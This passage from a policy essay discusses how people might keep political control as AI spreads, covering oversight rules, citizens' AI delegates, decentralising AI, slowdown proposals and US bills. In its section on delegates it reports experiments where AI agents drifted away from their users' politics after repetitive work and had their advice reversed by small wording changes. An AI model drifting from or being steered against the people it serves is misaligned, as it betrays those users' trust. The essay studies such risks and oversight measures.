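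Governments could make other rights less dependent on jobs. Germany's older stock corporations kept their worker directors after 1994 because the legal requirement depended on when a company was founded as well as how many people it employed. A similar law could preserve the number of worker directors a company had before it automated, and let former employees keep voting for them. The worker directors would still be a minority on the board, but they could see the company's plans and object to them.

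Hollywood writers have a right to residuals, which are payments for the reuse of films and programmes they wrote, even if they never work again. A guaranteed payment whenever a studio licensed their scripts for AI training would extend this right to the use of their work in training machines that may replace them. The 2026 agreement gives them only notice and a discussion, and it runs until May 2030, when the studios may need them less.

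## Keeping political decisions in human hands

Legal rights help people only while somebody enforces them, so people who lose their jobs also need to keep some control over their governments. Some proposals for keeping that control reserve important decisions for people, and some help citizens make those decisions well. Others try to stop anyone from controlling all of AI, or to slow AI down so that people have time to prepare.

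### Measuring who decides

People can lose influence gradually without noticing, so Kulveit and colleagues want to measure it. They would track the share of national income that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how much of what people read and watch is made by other people, what AI does in courts and security services, and whether elections still change what governments do.

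The effect of elections matters most but is the hardest to measure. Suppose AI drafts 80% of the regulations in each of two cities. In one, councillors rewrite many of the drafts, and the parking rules change when residents complain. In the other, councillors pass every draft and complaints change nothing. The figure is the same for both cities, although only the first city's residents have any influence.

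Researchers could instead compare what voters want with what the government later does, but a government would score very well on this measure if its AI had persuaded voters to want its policies. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

### Decisions reserved for people

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may do alone in some fields, and restrict its right to own assets or trade. Taxes on AI could pay for people to keep taking part in important work.

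Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps", because each one means giving up something valuable. If a bank could earn an extra $1 million a year by letting AI approve loans alone, it would probably accept a rule against doing so. If it could earn an extra $1 billion, it would look for a way round the rule, such as paying someone to click "approve". Countries face a similar temptation, so Kulveit and colleagues think the limits need international agreement.

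Whether to use armed force is probably the most important decision to reserve for people, because they would find it very hard to win back control of an automated army. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A similar promise about other weapons would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's order can look exactly like one that doesn't. An officer who approved every target the software suggested might also count as a person in control.

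### When a signature counts

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law whose rules take effect in stages, describes in more detail what oversight requires. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare benefit or asylum. Companies must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, reject their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

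The law lets a person overrule the system, but it doesn't ensure that she will. An official who reviews 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to open the file. If she also has to explain every disagreement with the software but never an approval, she will approve almost everything, and her review will be a formality however well trained she is.

A human reviewer has real authority only if she has enough time and information to form her own view and can disagree without being punished. There also has to be another way to get the work done if she says no. A minister may have the legal power to switch off the AI that runs the tax system, but he can't use that power if nobody on his staff still knows how to collect taxes. A government could test its reviewers by including decisions it knows to be wrong and counting how many they stop.

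In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe. He proposed requiring a public agency to justify a system, and to show that people can really oversee it, before adopting it. The public would then have a say while the system was still easy to refuse.

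In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. So a bank can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having a clerk sign the loan refusal.

If AI becomes much more accurate than its human reviewers, having them check its individual decisions will do little good. But many political decisions depend more on values than on accuracy. AI might predict better than any minister how many lives a lower speed limit would save and how much time drivers would lose. It would still be up to voters and their representatives to decide how much delay they would accept to save a life. They could make that choice and let AI work out the details.

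Free Systems argues that requiring a human signature on everything would lose the speed that makes AI useful. It proposes keeping human approval for steps such as releasing a powerful new model or letting AI into a new field. People would still need to know whether the AI was doing what they had asked, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing a very complex government might require more AI.

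### AI that works for voters

Free Systems' plan for "political superintelligence" has three parts. AI would help voters and officials understand politics, each citizen would have a tireless AI delegate, and rules would stop AI companies from controlling those delegates. To support the first part, Free Systems cites James Snyder and David Strömberg's study of American newspapers, which found that where newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder.

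A delegate could follow every school board meeting, claim benefits that its user didn't know about, and comment on proposed regulations. But Free Systems' own experiments found several problems:

- AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but found few articles from established newspapers.
- AI agents became more likely to talk like aggrieved Marxists after doing repetitive, grinding work, so a delegate could drift away from its user's politics.
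- Small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's advice on how to vote, which lobbyists could exploit.
- When a group of agents tried to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing else done.

Better engineering might solve these problems, but it wouldn't remove people's dependence on the companies that supply the delegates. Free Systems gives the example of a citizen who asks her delegate to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on. The company could change how its delegates behave at any time, and for millions of voters at once. Voters could switch to a competitor, but only if they noticed something was wrong.

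Free Systems proposes that delegates owe their users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical checks that would reveal a breach. The rules AI companies now publish for their models don't provide this, because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own rules and can change them whenever it likes. Free Systems suggests that a company could promise to let outsiders review and even halt its work if its competitors did the same. Arms control treaties work similarly, but they usually also need a way to detect cheating.

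### Spreading control of AI

Some critics think warnings about runaway machines distract people from who owns them. Senator Bernie Sanders fears that humanity could lose control of AI. An opinion piece in Common Dreams replies that a small class of owners already directs it towards its own ends. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing AI that outperforms people tends to concentrate decisions in "an engineering elite". They prefer AI that helps people create and cooperate.

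There are three main ways to spread control of AI, or at least to take it away from a few private owners. A government could own or direct AI, many developers could compete, or developers could publish their models for anyone to download and run. Each would do more to prevent rule by a few owners than to prevent a future in which no human is in charge.

| | If a few owners would rule | If no human would rule |
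|---|---|---|
| Public control | Puts officials in charge, whom voters can remove while elections still work | Lets one authority stop the systems, if its staff still understand them |
| Many competing developers | Lets customers and governments leave a developer that abuses its power | Probably makes this more likely, because developers that wait for human approval lose business |
| Open models | Lets people use AI that no company can alter | Makes it very hard for anyone to withdraw a dangerous model |

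Another danger of public control is that officials could become the few who rule. Competition offers some protection against this, but only about five companies develop the most advanced models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A government that falls out with one company can buy from another, but it has less choice if they all want the same law.

Open models would be useful for citizens' delegates, because a voter could run one on a computer that she or her local library controlled. But a voter who can run one copy of a model has less power than a company that can run a million. Open models also make limits on speed hard to enforce, since a government can't easily make people wait to use a model they have already downloaded.

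A mixture might work better than any of the three alone. A public regulator could oversee several competing developers, while citizens used open models to check on them all. The regulator would have to stop the developers from competing to remove people from decisions, because the open models couldn't do that.

### Calls to slow down

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely and control it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Requiring public buy-in would give the public a say in whether superintelligence should exist. But the statement doesn't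 explain who would decide that the public had agreed, or how governments would enforce the ban.

Many Americans seem to want AI to slow down. A poll described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown, and Pew Research Center surveys have found that more Americans are concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. But someone who wants AI to slow down may not want to wait longer for a cancer drug. Free Systems also points out that public demand affects companies only if people organise around it.

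Amodei announced a small slowdown of his own in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, and alignment is making the model behave as people intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

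The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will have very little effect on overall AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

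Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a much better new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days. The table shows how long the AI Futures Project expects these waits to delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work |
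|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain, and the forecast for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Five months could help a company fix a security problem, but it would give voters very little time to win lasting rights to a share of AI's income. A delay would help much with that only if it lasted for years and people used the time.

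### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
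| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Limits on the speed of progress | None | None | The regulator could set them |

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, more than three times the longest delay in the table of waiting periods.

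A separate bill from July would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A shutdown would remain technically possible, but a government would hesitate to order one if hospitals and food supplies depended on the system.

Whatever Congress passes, the regulator will need skilled staff. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology commented on an earlier proposal for government checks on models before release. It noted that such checks have force only if the agency can keep pace with every new model. It also said that legal liability for severe harm would give companies' other obligations consequences.

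Companies also try to shape the rules that would bind them. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act at the time and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to block. A month earlier, dozens of campaign groups had asked in a letter to the Senate for the government, rather than the companies, to set binding standards (ARI, 2026).

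None of the three bills is law. Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026) found no faster progress in the Senate, where Sanders wants to ban superintelligence (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

The three bills mainly address accidents and attacks and would do little to stop people from losing political influence. A model could pass every safety test and then replace most of a country's civil servants. The bills would still help indirectly by creating a public body whose staff understood advanced AI and had the legal power to say no to AI developers.

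### The case against slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports some slowing but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that it will bring great benefits in areas such as medicine, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

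The worry about other countries is the most relevant to political power. If an authoritarian government got far ahead in AI, it might be able to dictate to democracies, and their citizens would lose their say anyway. But if a democracy got ahead instead, that wouldn't protect its citizens from their own government or from the companies that built the AI.

Lifland agrees that the United States shouldn't simply fall behind, but he would still pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would use the pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. His plan therefore depends on whether the two governments could agree on limits and check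 each other's compliance.

Slowing AI down also gives power to whoever controls the slowdown. A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block a model that helps the opposition. Amodei wants a clear legal process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland also supports the power to block models, but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is undeveloped.

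### Institutions that set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people on both sides of this argument pay too little attention to institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence will remove this limit. They also criticise those who defend existing institutions against any change.

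Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years. An enthusiast may forget about the trials, and a sceptic may treat the delay as final. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, for example by doing some of the testing on computers.

They also want societies to become more resilient to harmful AI when prevention fails. They consider resilience the most neglected defence, and an important one because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. For political decisions, resilience could mean paper ballots, several AI suppliers, and officials who regularly practise running essential services without AI.

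Their view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Kapoor and colleagues recently found some evidence for their view when they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But this evidence concerns only what AI can do now, while their main claim is that institutions will hold back even very capable AI.

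That claim is plausible for hospitals and courts, which change slowly and face little competition. It is less plausible for software companies and armies, which risk losing to a faster rival. Slow institutions would also give voters more time to act than any waiting period companies have proposed.

But the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want could take away some of the power that slow institutions give people. A drug regulator's human reviewers delay new medicines, and they can also refuse to approve them. If the regulator replaced its reviewers with AI, patients would get medicines sooner, but fewer people could refuse approval. The regulator could avoid some of this loss by using AI to speed up the tests and paperwork while leaving the final decision to people who had time to study the results.
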